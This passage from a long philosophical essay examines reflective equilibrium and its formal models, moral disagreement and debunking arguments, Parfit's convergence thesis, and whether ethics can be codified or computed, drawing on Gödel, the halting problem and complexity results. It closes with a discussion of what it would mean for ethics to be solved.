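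1. The program selects Duties as her theory, because this one principle implies all three verdicts. Account is about 0.948, since Duties conflicts with Maximising and has implications that she hasn't accepted yet. Systematicity and faithfulness are both 1, so the total is 0.35 × 0.948 + 0.55 + 0.10, or about 0.982.
2. She now gives up Maximising, accepts Duties, and concludes that Nora may not break her promise. Account rises to 1 and faithfulness falls to about 0.980, for a total of about 0.998.
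3. Another round changes nothing, so the process stops.

The contradiction is gone, as defenders of the method would hope. But if we swap the weights on account and faithfulness, the agent keeps Maximising even though her theory contradicts it. Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, but they leave open how to choose those weights. Their program also counts every commitment equally, whereas a real utilitarian may be far surer of Maximising than of any verdict about Omar.

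### Where different starting points lead

Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always stops. The pool is finite and the total score never falls, so an agent cannot keep revisiting the same positions. She may stop below the highest available score, because each step changes only her theory or only her commitments. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% ended at the highest available score. Of these, 75% were also full equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

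Later tests were less encouraging. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the program on pools of 12 to 18 sentences. They describe the share of full equilibria as rather low overall and conclude that performance depends heavily on the setup. Even these pools are small compared with a reconstruction of one famous article about trolleys, which needs 25 sentences and so has roughly 850 billion possible sets of commitments.

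An agent can also reach different equilibria from the same starting point. If she starts with all five verdicts in the table and neither principle, Duties and Maximising do equally well, and the program picks one at random. Depending on that choice, she could become a utilitarian or an opponent of utilitarianism, and she would be in full equilibrium either way.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, studied this problem with ten simulated agents who consider cases one at a time. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can change the typical case, change the limit, drop the intuition or postpone the decision. Agents who started with different principles ended in nearly ten different equilibria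 on average. Agents who started with the same principle often diverged too, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another chance to choose differently. Agents reliably agreed only if they shared almost everything, including the order in which they considered cases.

*Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025), a survey of recent work, describes more encouraging results for the method. In simulations by Andreas Freivogel, two agents rarely reached the same view, but their views were much more likely to be compatible at the end than at the start. In a later model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, agents who told each other their verdicts were more likely to converge. Such convergence is useful for a committee that has to agree, but it is weaker as evidence about ethics, since agents who treat each other's verdicts as precedents would converge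 on a mistake just as readily.

### Whether coherence is evidence of truth

Richard Brandt objected to reflective equilibrium in 1979 on the grounds that moral beliefs, like a novel, can be coherent without being true. He argued that nobody had given a reason to think that the judgments people feel confident about are credible. If they aren't, making them fit together doesn't help. A slaveholder who is calm, well informed about most things and sincerely convinced that some people are born to serve could adjust his principles until they matched his convictions perfectly.

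Defenders answer that every inquiry has to start from some judgments. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, point out that critics of intuition use it too. Singer, for example, calls some basic moral principles "rational intuitions". A scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism could outwardly follow the scientific method and still reach absurd conclusions, but we don't blame the method.

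This is a good answer to anyone who claims to do ethics without relying on moral judgments, but it doesn't answer Brandt, because scientists can also check their judgments by observation and experiment. Wide equilibrium requires the slaveholder to consider any new arguments he meets, but he can weigh them only with the judgments he already has. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, accepts that a conscientious person can reach equilibrium without being justified in accepting the resulting principles. We then have to look at where the person's judgments came from and whether they are any good.

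### Philosophers and the order of questions

Psychologists have found that ordinary people's moral judgments vary with the order and wording of questions, even when the thing being judged stays the same, which is a sign that they may be unreliable. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, some philosophers responded with the "expertise defence", which holds that results about laypeople don't carry over to trained philosophers.

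In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics the same moral scenarios in different orders. The order affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium in particular, because a principle that someone adopts to fit unstable judgments can be unstable too.

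For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group with degrees in other fields. Participants judged two trolley cases, some starting with the switch case and others with a more troubling one. They also answered versions of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in three chance of saving everyone. In the original 1981 study, 72% preferred the certain option, but only 22% did when Tversky and Kahneman described it as 400 people dying.

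Philosophers were no less susceptible to the order and wording of the cases than the other academics. A forced delay, during which participants were encouraged to think about different versions of the case, didn't reduce these effects. Familiarity with the cases, a stable prior opinion and expertise on the issue didn't reduce them either.

These studies don't show that all moral judgments are this fragile, because researchers choose cases on which people are torn. Nobody has found an order of questions that makes philosophers approve of torturing children for fun. But people consult a moral theory mostly about the cases on which they are torn. A philosopher seeking wide reflective equilibrium can take the psychological findings into account, for instance by trusting her verdict on the footbridge case less. It is harder for her to know what her verdict would have been if she had seen the cases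 in another order, because she has already seen them.

### The evolutionary debunking argument

Order effects cast doubt on some judgments. Sharon Street's argument, from 2006, threatens all of them, at least if moral realism is true:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced which moral judgments people find plausible, such as that we should care for our children and return favours.
2. It did so because these judgments led our ancestors to act in ways that helped them reproduce. This explanation works whether or not the judgments are true.
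3. According to realists, moral truths don't depend on our attitudes.
4. So unless something connects selection with these truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our judgments matched them.
5. Nothing does, so if realism is true, we have no good reason to trust our moral judgments.

Street rejects realism because she thinks we know some moral truths. If what is valuable depends on what we value, it is no surprise that our judgments about it are often right.

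A realist could deny premise 2 and say that our ancestors did better *because* they recognised moral truths. But this reply adds an unexplained ability to a theory that works without it. Parents who feed their children have more descendants than parents who don't, even if nobody has any duties.

The leading realist reply denies step 5 instead. David Enoch proposes that survival is, in general, good. If he is right, selection pushes creatures towards true judgments, because it favours those who value what helps them survive. The judgments and the truths don't cause each other, but their connection is no coincidence, because survival explains both. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation.

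The obvious objection is that "survival is good" is one of the judgments in doubt. Charles Darwin imagined people raised like hive-bees, whose unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among them could argue that killing brothers is good, that selection favoured those who thought so, and that their moral sense is therefore reliable. Enoch's supporters answer that we can't show our eyes are reliable without using them, either. That is true, but we have to mention tigers to explain why seeing them helped our ancestors, while we can explain why valuing their children helped them without mentioning value. So Enoch shows that realists can accept evolution without contradiction, but his explanation doesn't help someone who wonders whether our moral sense is better than the bees'.

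The argument also depends on how much of morality evolution explains. Humans evolved to do simple arithmetic, but then worked out much mathematics that would not have helped their ancestors survive. If people can reason about ethics in a similar way, premise 1 may be true of our first reactions but much less true of our considered views.

### What philosophers believe

Perhaps trained people who reason carefully will at least agree in the end. They don't yet. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world, and these are the figures for their main target group:

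| Question | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Moral realism | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |

Respondents could choose more than one theory. In the first survey in 2009, 56% of 931 philosophers favoured realism. The second survey covered a wider population, so the rise in support doesn't show that people changed their minds.

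Most of these philosophers think there are moral facts, but fewer than two in five support any one theory of what those facts are. If exactly one of the three theories is correct, at least 63% did not pick it. That would be a poor record for experts, although many of them work on other subjects and have no special knowledge of ethics.

### Parfit's mountain

Derek Parfit thought that the disagreement was shallower than it looks. *On What Matters* (2011) argues that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists have been climbing the same mountain on different sides. Parfit begins with a revised version of Kant's test and reasons roughly like this:

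1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
2. Certain principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
3. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose these principles.
4. Nobody has personal reasons strong enough to make this choice irrational.
5. No significantly different principles are ones that everyone could rationally choose.
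6. So everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best.

The conclusion is a form of rule consequentialism. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and Parfit argued that these would be the same principles that this form of rule consequentialism supports.

The argument depends heavily on Premise 4. In Sidgwick's problem, a woman on a pier can save two strangers by sacrificing her own life. Parfit thinks she could rationally either jump in or stay where she is, so she could rationally choose a principle that requires her to jump. An egoist denies that jumping would be rational. Other people might accept that it would be, but doubt that a principle binds her merely because she *could* rationally choose it, when she could just as rationally refuse.

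Critics also objected that Parfit had to change the theories to make them agree. Scanlon allows people to object to a principle only on their own behalf, so that many small complaints can't add up to defeat one large one. Parfit asks contractualists to drop this restriction, which for many of them was the point of the theory. Susan Wolf, in a commentary published with the book, argued that the three traditions respond to different values and that a single principle may lose some of them, such as the Kantian respect for a person's autonomy. Parfit's argument also leaves out act consequentialists. Maximising would require the surgeon to kill the healthy patient, while the rules that would make things go best probably forbid it, since people would be terrified of hospitals if surgeons did this.

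Parfit revised all three theories with the others in view, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if three teams had worked separately and arrived at one theory. The agreement does show that someone can combine much of each tradition without contradiction, which many people had doubted.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a general version of this in 1785. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. If all 101 copied the answer from the same teacher, their agreement is no more reliable than the teacher's opinion.

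Agreement is good evidence only if the people who agree are better than chance at this kind of question and reached their answers at least partly independently. We can tell that mathematicians meet the first condition because others can check their proofs, and that weather forecasters meet it because we find out whether it rained. In ethics we usually judge people's competence by whether they reason carefully and get the easy cases right. Those are reasonable signs, but a careful reasoner can still be wrong about the hard cases, and we rely on other people's moral judgments to identify the easy ones.

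Moral judgments are also rarely independent. Philosophers read the same books and teach each other's students, and all humans share an evolutionary history. Nearly everyone agrees that parents should put their own children first. Natural selection would have produced this agreement whether or not the claim is true, so the number of people who agree is very little evidence for it.

Disagreement is easier to interpret. Brun and colleagues describe Folke Tersman's proposal that if people as competent as you reject one of your judgments, you should no longer count it as a considered judgment and should leave it out when you look for equilibrium. This would remove some of the prejudices that lead people to different conclusions. But Tersman accepts that it would also leave fewer judgments, so more theories would fit them equally well. A doctor who set aside everything that competent people dispute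 would lose both Maximising and Worst-off, and would have little left to help her divide the medicine.

Agreement on a moral claim is most informative when people had reasons to resist the claim. If slaveholders who examined the arguments came to agree that they must free their slaves, neither profit nor upbringing would explain their agreement. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that evolution doesn't easily explain belief in Sidgwick's principle of universal good either, because natural selection is unlikely to have favoured people who gave strangers' interests the same weight as their own. If they are right, widespread agreement on the principle would be better evidence than widespread agreement that parents should put their own children first. But philosophers don't agree on the principle, and many of those who reject it do so because they think parents should favour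 their own children.

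## Whether ethics can be captured in axioms or computed

Suppose philosophers one day agreed about parents, promises, trolleys and every other case they had discussed. They might still be unable to turn their agreement into a formal model, because ethics could lack any of three properties:

- Codifiability: finitely many principles, together with the non-moral facts, yield all the right verdicts.
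- Completeness: every moral question has an answer.
- Computability: some step-by-step procedure finds the answer.

The principles must describe acts without using moral words, since otherwise "do what is right" would codify the whole of ethics. A theory can have one of these properties without the others. "Never kill" is a short code that a program could apply to clearly described acts, but it doesn't help the doctor divide her medicine. Someone could believe that a wise person can see the answer to every moral question, but that nobody could write down principles that yield all the answers.

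### McDowell on kindness

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, defends a view of this kind. He describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require. She can't just avoid upsetting people, because sometimes it matters more that somebody has a right to something, so she has to see which consideration matters in each case. If she misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend, she has seen the friend's trouble as the important fact. McDowell doubts that any ranking of concerns fixed in advance could replace this ability. He thinks that however carefully she wrote down her outlook as rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes strike her as wrong, even though she hadn't changed her mind.

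McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that moral judgments made without a rule can be more than a series of reactions. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits his understanding of the instruction as well as ours. We expect people to write 1002 because we share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and McDowell argues that no mechanism in their heads could better guarantee that they will. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, depending on it doesn't make moral judgment irrational.

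This is a good defence of judgment without rules, but it does not show that ethics has no complete set of rules. The rule "add 2" codifies its series, whatever our understanding of the rule depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that Wittgenstein's considerations apply wherever people use concepts or reason. If Kant's categorical imperative were no worse off than the basic rules of logic, Kantians would have little to worry about. The fact that wise people judge without consulting principles does not prove much either, because fluent speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks.

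McDowell's case therefore depends on his prediction that exceptions will keep turning up, which he supports mainly by saying that the alternative is implausible.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy holds that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case, against it in another, and make no difference in a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of breaking the law. The illegality of an act is often a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if someone wants to protest against a law that interferes with people's private lives. Similarly, wiping a sweating man's brow is usually considerate, but if he is sweating because he is torturing someone, his discomfort gives us no reason to help.

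Generalists, who think morality depends on principles, reply that a more general principle can explain the switch. For example, we might have reason to obey laws that stay within their proper limits and reason to protest against laws that don't. This principle stays the same whether illegality counts for or against an act. Kant's view of happiness arguably has the same structure, since it holds that making someone happy counts in an act's favour only if the act is consistent with the categorical imperative. So Dancy could be right about reasons even if ethics is codifiable.

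Dancy answers that such principles keep needing more conditions. "I promised" becomes "I promised, and the act isn't immoral", and then "I promised, the act isn't immoral, and nobody forced me to promise". He adds that the longer version is no longer a reason. The absence of force isn't why someone keeps a promise; it only allows the promise to count as a reason. That seems right, but a person writing axioms doesn't need to separate reasons from the conditions that allow them to count, as long as the full list is finite.

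Nobody has shown whether a finite set of principles can explain every moral truth. The philosopher Richard Holton has described a view on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue, by contrast, that people could not judge new cases reliably unless a finite number of considerations interacted in regular ways. McDowell would deny that such regularity makes learning easier to explain, since a pupil who has seen only a few examples would have to guess a complete formula from them. Other critics doubt that anyone judges completely new cases reliably.

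If a program always gave the right moral verdict, its code would be a finite text that yields every verdict. But the code might consist of billions of numbers in which nobody could recognise any reasons. Dancy could accept that such a program is possible. Both sides of this debate generally agree that an enormous list linking natural features to moral verdicts would not count as a set of principles, because it would not explain the verdicts.

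### Concepts outside their normal range

Principles that work in everyday life may fail in extreme cases. One argument for this, called "moral indefinability", is that our moral reactions evolved in small groups under conflicting selection pressures, so we should not expect principles based on them to give consistent answers about trillions of people or minds unlike ours. Many of our concepts also lack exact boundaries. People can tell that a dog is alive and a stone isn't, but viruses and fires are harder to classify, and "welfare" may have similar borderline cases.

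Any precise definition of welfare causes trouble when someone maximises it. If welfare is pleasure, a maximiser who could replace everyone with happier people would have to kill us all. We can add an exception, or use one principle for small numbers of people and another for large ones, but the boundary will look arbitrary. On this view, no simple, precise and non-arbitrary theory gives acceptable answers to every dilemma. We could appeal to what we would believe after ideal reflection, but there may be many ways to idealise a person, with different results.

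A moral realist could reply that evolution also gave us intuitions about how objects move, and these fail near the speed of light even though there are definite facts about motion at that speed. Similarly, unfamiliar cases might show only that our moral intuitions are unreliable there. The original argument is much stronger if moral claims resemble preferences, because there may be no fact about whether someone would like a food unlike anything she has eaten.

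### What Gödel's theorem implies for ethics

People sometimes hope to settle completeness with a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, it applies to any formal system that meets three conditions:

- It is consistent.
- A mechanical procedure can tell which statements are its axioms.
- It contains a certain amount of arithmetic, including both addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

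Every such system is incomplete, which here means that its language contains a statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

Gödel assigned a code number to every formula and every proof, so that "n is the code of a proof of formula F" became a statement about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that the system proves to be equivalent to "no number is the code of a proof of G". If the system proved G, it would also prove that such a number exists, and so contradict itself. J. Barkley Rosser later adjusted the sentence so that a consistent system can't disprove it either.

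G, the unprovable sentence that Gödel's method produces, is about arithmetic. It states that no whole number has a certain property, which we can check for any given number by calculation. The unprovable sentence is still about numbers if the system also contains axioms about promises and killing, so Gödel's method leaves open whether the moral axioms settle every question about promises.

But a moral question can depend on G. Suppose Nora promises to help Omar if G is true, and is otherwise free to go to her concert. The system can't prove that she has to help him. This gap is mathematical, though, and we can close it by reasoning outside the system. If the system is consistent, G is true, so she should help. We could also add G as an axiom, but the enlarged system would have an unprovable sentence of its own.

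Some useful theories don't meet the third condition. Alfred Tarski showed that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, is complete, and that a procedure can decide every sentence in it. For a fixed list of patients and treatments, the doctor's sums and comparisons can be expressed in this theory. A model to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply can still be incomplete for ordinary reasons. If the doctor deletes Maximising without replacing it, her model no longer implies anything about what is right.

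### Where moral gaps might come from

Vagueness is a more likely source of gaps in ethics itself. Suppose it is an axiom that breaking a promise for a small gain is wrong, and someone offers Nora money to break hers. One pound is a small gain and a million pounds isn't, but no amount seems to be the largest small gain. Some philosophers think there is an exact limit that we can't discover. Others think that for some amounts in between, it is neither true nor false that the gain is small, so the axiom gives no answer. A programmer could set the limit at £100, but nothing in morality would support the model's definite verdict on £99.

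Values may also be incomparable. Suppose a council has to choose between restoring a medieval chapel and paying for a hospice bed, and neither option seems better. A slight improvement to one, such as a nicer view from the hospice window, doesn't seem to settle the choice, as it would if the two were exactly equal in value. One explanation is that the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Another is that one is better and we can't tell which. If they are incomparable, a model that ranks every pair of options is mistaken, and Harsanyi's completeness axiom is false.

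In a genuine moral dilemma, a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. For example, a mother's two children are drowning, too far apart for her to reach both. Perhaps she ought to save the first and also ought to save the second. In standard deontic logic, these two obligations lead to a contradiction, since saving one child means not saving the other. Anyone who believes such dilemmas exist therefore needs a different logic.

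Others say that her only overall duty is to save one of them. W. D. Ross's theory allows this by distinguishing what counts in favour of an act from what a person ought to do overall. Each child's danger is a reason to save that child, and the reason she can't act on remains. This explains why she would feel terrible even though she had done nothing wrong. But we can't tell from her grief alone which description is correct, because we would expect her to grieve in either case.

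### Why no program can predict every forbidden act

An ethical rule can have a definite answer in every case even if no procedure can find all the answers. Suppose an ethics has a single rule: never start a program that will at some point release the poison in a certain tank. The rule is short and precise, and every program either will release the poison or won't. But no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule forbids starting it.

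The proof uses the halting problem, which Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, cites as an example of a problem that no algorithm can solve. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If there were such a predictor, someone could write a program that asks for a prediction about itself and then does the opposite. The rest of the proof takes four steps:

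1. Suppose there is a program, Checker, that reads the code of any program and always correctly reports whether that program will ever release the poison.
2. Take any program Q, and write a new program that first runs Q in a simulation with no access to the tank. If the simulation finishes, the new program opens the tank.
3. The new program releases the poison if Q eventually stops, and never does if Q runs forever.
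4. By giving Checker the new program's code, without ever running it, we could find out whether Q stops. This would work for every Q, which contradicts Turing's result. So Checker can't exist.

The same proof works for any forbidden act that a program could perform and that the simulation can block.

It rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. We can easily show that a program with no connection to the tank will never open it. A checker could instead report "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and engineers could run only the programs it reports as safe. They would reject some harmless programs, but they could write new ones that are easier to check, for example by limiting how often each loop can repeat. Dennis and Fisher could check their emergency landings because they had a finite number of cases to explore.

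Real computers also have limited memory, so in principle a checker could follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states. A question can therefore require far too much computation to settle, even if a procedure would eventually find the answer.

### The cost of finding the right act

Suppose the director of a clinic has 30 possible improvements, such as opening on Sundays or buying a scanner, and wants to adopt the combination that does the most good. If the benefits simply add up, she can consider each improvement once and adopt the ones that help. But the scanner may be useless without extra staff. If improvements can interact in any way, she has to consider all 1,073,741,823 combinations, because any one she skips might be the best. At one per second, this would take 34 years.

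Stenseke obtains this result for a consequentialist who can instantly look up the outcome of any plan. If the order of actions matters, there are even more plans to compare, since four actions allow 15 combinations but 64 ordered sequences. In reality, nobody can look outcomes up, so they have to be predicted. A standard way to do this is with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more or less likely. Calculating probabilities in such networks, whether exactly or approximately, is "NP-hard", which means that a fast method would also give us a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

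Following a rule against killing takes little calculation, but somebody has to work out which rules to follow. If the rules must be ones that everybody has reason to accept, this requires predicting how people will respond to each other, and Stenseke reports that many such problems in game theory are intractable. Reasoning with rules can be hard too. For one deontic logic about what agents bring about, no program can decide for every formula whether it could be true.

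Virtue ethicists emphasise learning from experience, but this also has limits. Suppose someone predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. Whatever method she uses, she will get every day right in one of the eight possible sequences, one day wrong in three sequences, two days wrong in another three, and every day wrong in the last. If all eight are equally likely, no method beats guessing. She can do better only by assuming that some patterns are more likely than others. A machine that learns from examples of courage likewise needs assumptions about which new cases resemble the old ones. Stenseke argues that these assumptions need a moral justification. They serve much the same purpose as McDowell's shared sense of similarity.

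Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This follows if a perfect machine must solve every possible problem exactly, but few people would require that of a machine or a person. Most of the results concern the worst cases, and many real choices involve few options or have a structure that makes them easier. For example, a machine can easily check the 15 combinations of four actions. A machine could also give an approximate answer, but Stenseke points out that deciding how far from the best answer is morally acceptable is another moral question.

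### A standard that nobody can fully apply

A correct theory could still be useful even if applying it in full required too much computation. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used their utilitarian principle as a criterion of which acts are right, not as a strict procedure for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with investing, where "buy low and sell high" describes success but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice.

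The clinic's director can't search a billion combinations, but if a colleague suggests one, she may be able to estimate whether it is better than her current plan. She can also test a rule of thumb, such as "hire staff before buying equipment", on a small clinic with ten possible improvements. That clinic has only 1,023 combinations, so a computer could check them all and measure how much less good the rule achieves than the best combination. This measurement requires a standard of what is good.

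The theory would also help us judge people's mistakes. Suppose the director chooses the best plan she could reasonably have found, and somebody later discovers a better one. The theory implies that her choice was not the best, but it doesn't follow that she deserves blame. She would deserve blame if she had known about the better plan and ignored it to save herself some work.

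## What it would mean for ethics to be solved

The clinic's director could know the correct moral theory and still miss the best plan, because there are too many combinations to check. Whether ethics is solved in her world depends on what "solved" means, and people use the word in at least six senses.

| Sense | Ethics is solved when |
|---|---|
| Known theory | A true and complete moral theory exists, and people know it |
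| Procedure | People have a procedure that gives the right answer to every practical question |
| Convergence | Informed people agree about ethics and go on agreeing |
| Method | People have a sound way to answer moral questions, even if most answers are still to come |
| Enough to act | People have settled enough to act well, whatever else stays open |
| Confusion | Somebody has shown that the question rests on a mistake |

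The director has a known theory without a procedure. The reverse is also possible, for example if a machine always gave the right verdict for reasons nobody could state. "Confusion" could also count as a solution, since mathematicians regard the ancient problem of squaring the circle as solved because they proved that nobody can do it with ruler and compass. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody needs to square the circle, and the doctor still has to decide what to do with her medicine.

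"Enough to act" is a less modest criterion than it sounds, because people need a moral standard to judge whether they are acting well. Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, points out that people once believed slavery was justifiable as widely as they now believe it isn't. An ancient slaveholder could have thought his society had settled enough moral questions to act well.

### Three ways to solve a game

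Researchers distinguish several grades of solution for board games, which Takizawa (2024) defines in *Semi-Strongly Solved*. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play, even if we don't know how to play perfectly. For example, we can prove that the first player can always win at Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always wins. The first player could put a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if she had gone second, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Since Hex can't end in a draw, it follows that the first player has one, but the proof doesn't show what it is.

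A game is weakly solved if we also have a strategy that guarantees this result from the start, whatever the opponent does. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proved by computer that perfect play leads to a draw, and wrote a program that never loses. A strong solution gives the best move in every position that legal play can reach, including those reached through the player's own blunders.

A moral realist who is sure there is a right answer about Nora's promise, but doesn't know what it is, believes something like what an ultra-weak solution would establish, though without a proof like the one for Hex. A weak solution to ethics would always work for someone who had followed it from the beginning, however badly other people behaved, but it might give her no advice once she had broken it. Chisholm's Jones, who ought to go and help his neighbours but doesn't, needs advice for this situation.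 Everybody has done something wrong, so a weak solution would be of limited use to people.

A weak solution that guarantees a draw may also miss the chance to win when the opponent makes a mistake. A moral procedure might similarly guarantee that the clinic stays open but make poor use of an unexpected donation. Takizawa's semi-strong solution gives the best reply to every mistake by the opponent, as long as the player makes none of her own. In Connect Four, legal play can reach 9,074 times as many positions as this solution covers, so most of the work in a strong solution can go into positions that a careful player never reaches.

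Ethics differs from games in that people disagree about what counts as winning. The rules of Othello specify that the player with more stones at the end wins, and anyone can count the stones. Maximising and Worst-off, by contrast, are competing rules for how to score an outcome.

### Four test cases

To see how far the six senses come apart, consider four possible futures:

- **Oracle:** an oracle states the true moral axioms but gives no reasons.
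- **Breeding:** everyone agrees about ethics because a government has bred out dissent.
- **Indifference:** philosophers prove a complete moral theory from premises that everyone knows to be true, and nobody behaves any differently.
- **Stalemate:** two incompatible theories survive every test that anyone can think of.

| Sense | Oracle | Breeding | Indifference | Stalemate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
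| Known theory | If people can tell that the oracle is right | No | Yes | No |
| Procedure | If people can apply the axioms | No | If people can apply the theory | Only where the theories agree |
| Convergence | If people believe the oracle | Apparently | Yes, in belief | No |
| Method | No | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Enough to act | If people believe the oracle | No | Yes | If the theories agree about the choices people face |
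| Confusion | No | No | No | Perhaps |

Suppose the oracle says that Maximising is true. If people checked its answers on arithmetic and the weather and found no errors, they would have some reason to trust it. But if it added that the surgeon must kill the healthy patient, many people would conclude that the oracle was broken. Those who still believed it would know what to do without understanding why. That might be enough for the surgeon to act on, but the surgeon couldn't explain to the patient's family why the killing was right.

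Suppose a government allows only people who find Worst-off obvious to have children. After enough generations everyone will accept Worst-off, and the agreement may last. Selecting for Maximising would have produced equally stable agreement on that axiom instead. Counting only agreement among people who are well informed and under no pressure might not exclude such cases, because the descendants might meet both conditions. Their agreement is suspect because selection made the axiom seem obvious to them, and natural selection shaped our own moral reactions too.

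In *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), Michael Dickens argues that if nobody stops natural selection, the dominant moral belief in the very long run will be that people should spread their own genes and do nothing else. One reader objected in the comments that religions have long told people to be fruitful and multiply without such a belief taking over. Dickens thinks humans have not been intelligent for long enough for selection to have had this effect.

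Julia Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, doubts that agreement among philosophers is evidence even without any breeding. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, and each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from this bias. Smith infers that we lack good reason to think philosophers do better than chance on many philosophical questions, and that their agreement therefore gives us no reason to believe what they agree on. This seems too strong, because a bias towards one's existing opinions would tend to preserve disagreement. It would not explain why people who began with opposite views came to agree.

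Solving ethics would not necessarily make people good, because someone might accept the solution and not care about following it. Similarly, the board game Othello remains solved even if everybody plays it badly. Some philosophers would say such indifference is impossible, because a person who isn't moved at all by a moral judgment doesn't sincerely accept it. If they are wrong, a solution could be complete and have no effect. Dickens worries less about altruists who disagree with each other than about powerful people who don't care to help anyone.

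When two theories both survive the tests, one may be true and the tests too weak to show it, or there may be no right answer where the theories differ. The stalemate doesn't show which explanation is correct, so it doesn't establish that the question is confused. The two theories may still agree about a great deal. Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that objectivity in ethics need not be all or nothing, and that one part of morality might have true answers on which we could all agree while other questions had none. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the passage in its review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*.

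### Parfit on how young ethics is

Parfit was optimistic about ethics because few people had worked on it without religion. His list of those who had, which the blog post *Parfit on the Birth of Ethics* (2006) reproduces, includes Hume and Sidgwick, and perhaps Buddha, Confucius and a few ancient Greeks and Romans. Most of the atheist philosophers who followed Sidgwick studied the meaning of moral language rather than which acts are right. According to Parfit, many people began studying non-religious ethics systematically in the 1960s. He thought it was too early to predict whether everyone would reach agreement, as in mathematics.

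Rosen doubts that religion was the obstacle. The dominant tradition in Western Christianity holds that God commands what people can recognise as good by their own reason, which is why Catholic thinkers could take so much of their ethics from Aristotle. Non-religious people also disagree about life and death, justice and equality. Removing religion would therefore not end the disagreement, though it might make some of it easier to discuss.

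In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers (2014) proposes measuring a subject's progress by "collective convergence to the truth" on its big questions. By his count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert listed in 1900 and partly solved seven more. By contrast, philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

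Chalmers allows that philosophers have made progress in weaker senses. They often agree that a particular theory is wrong, and an individual or a small group may have reached the truth without convincing everyone else. So somebody may already have solved ethics in the sense of knowing the true theory, but the rest of us would have trouble distinguishing this person from the many others who are equally sure of a different theory.

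Parfit wanted more than that. He wrote that "it would be a tragedy if there was no single true morality", and thought that unresolvable disagreements would give us reasons to doubt that any moral principles are true. Ethics is a young subject, which gives some hope that we will resolve our disagreements, but only if more work on it leads to agreement, as it did in physics but not in astrology.

### Which disagreements facts could settle

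Dickens expects new facts to eliminate almost all moral disagreement, while accepting that facts alone can't fully determine what we ought to do. Some cases are easy. Whether you may drive a bulldozer through a house depends on whether anyone lives there. Dickens is more interested in questions like these:

- How intense are different people's experiences, compared with each other?
- Do two identical copies of a mind experience twice as much as one?
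- Is there a deep fact about what makes someone the same person over time?
- Can our actions have infinitely large effects?

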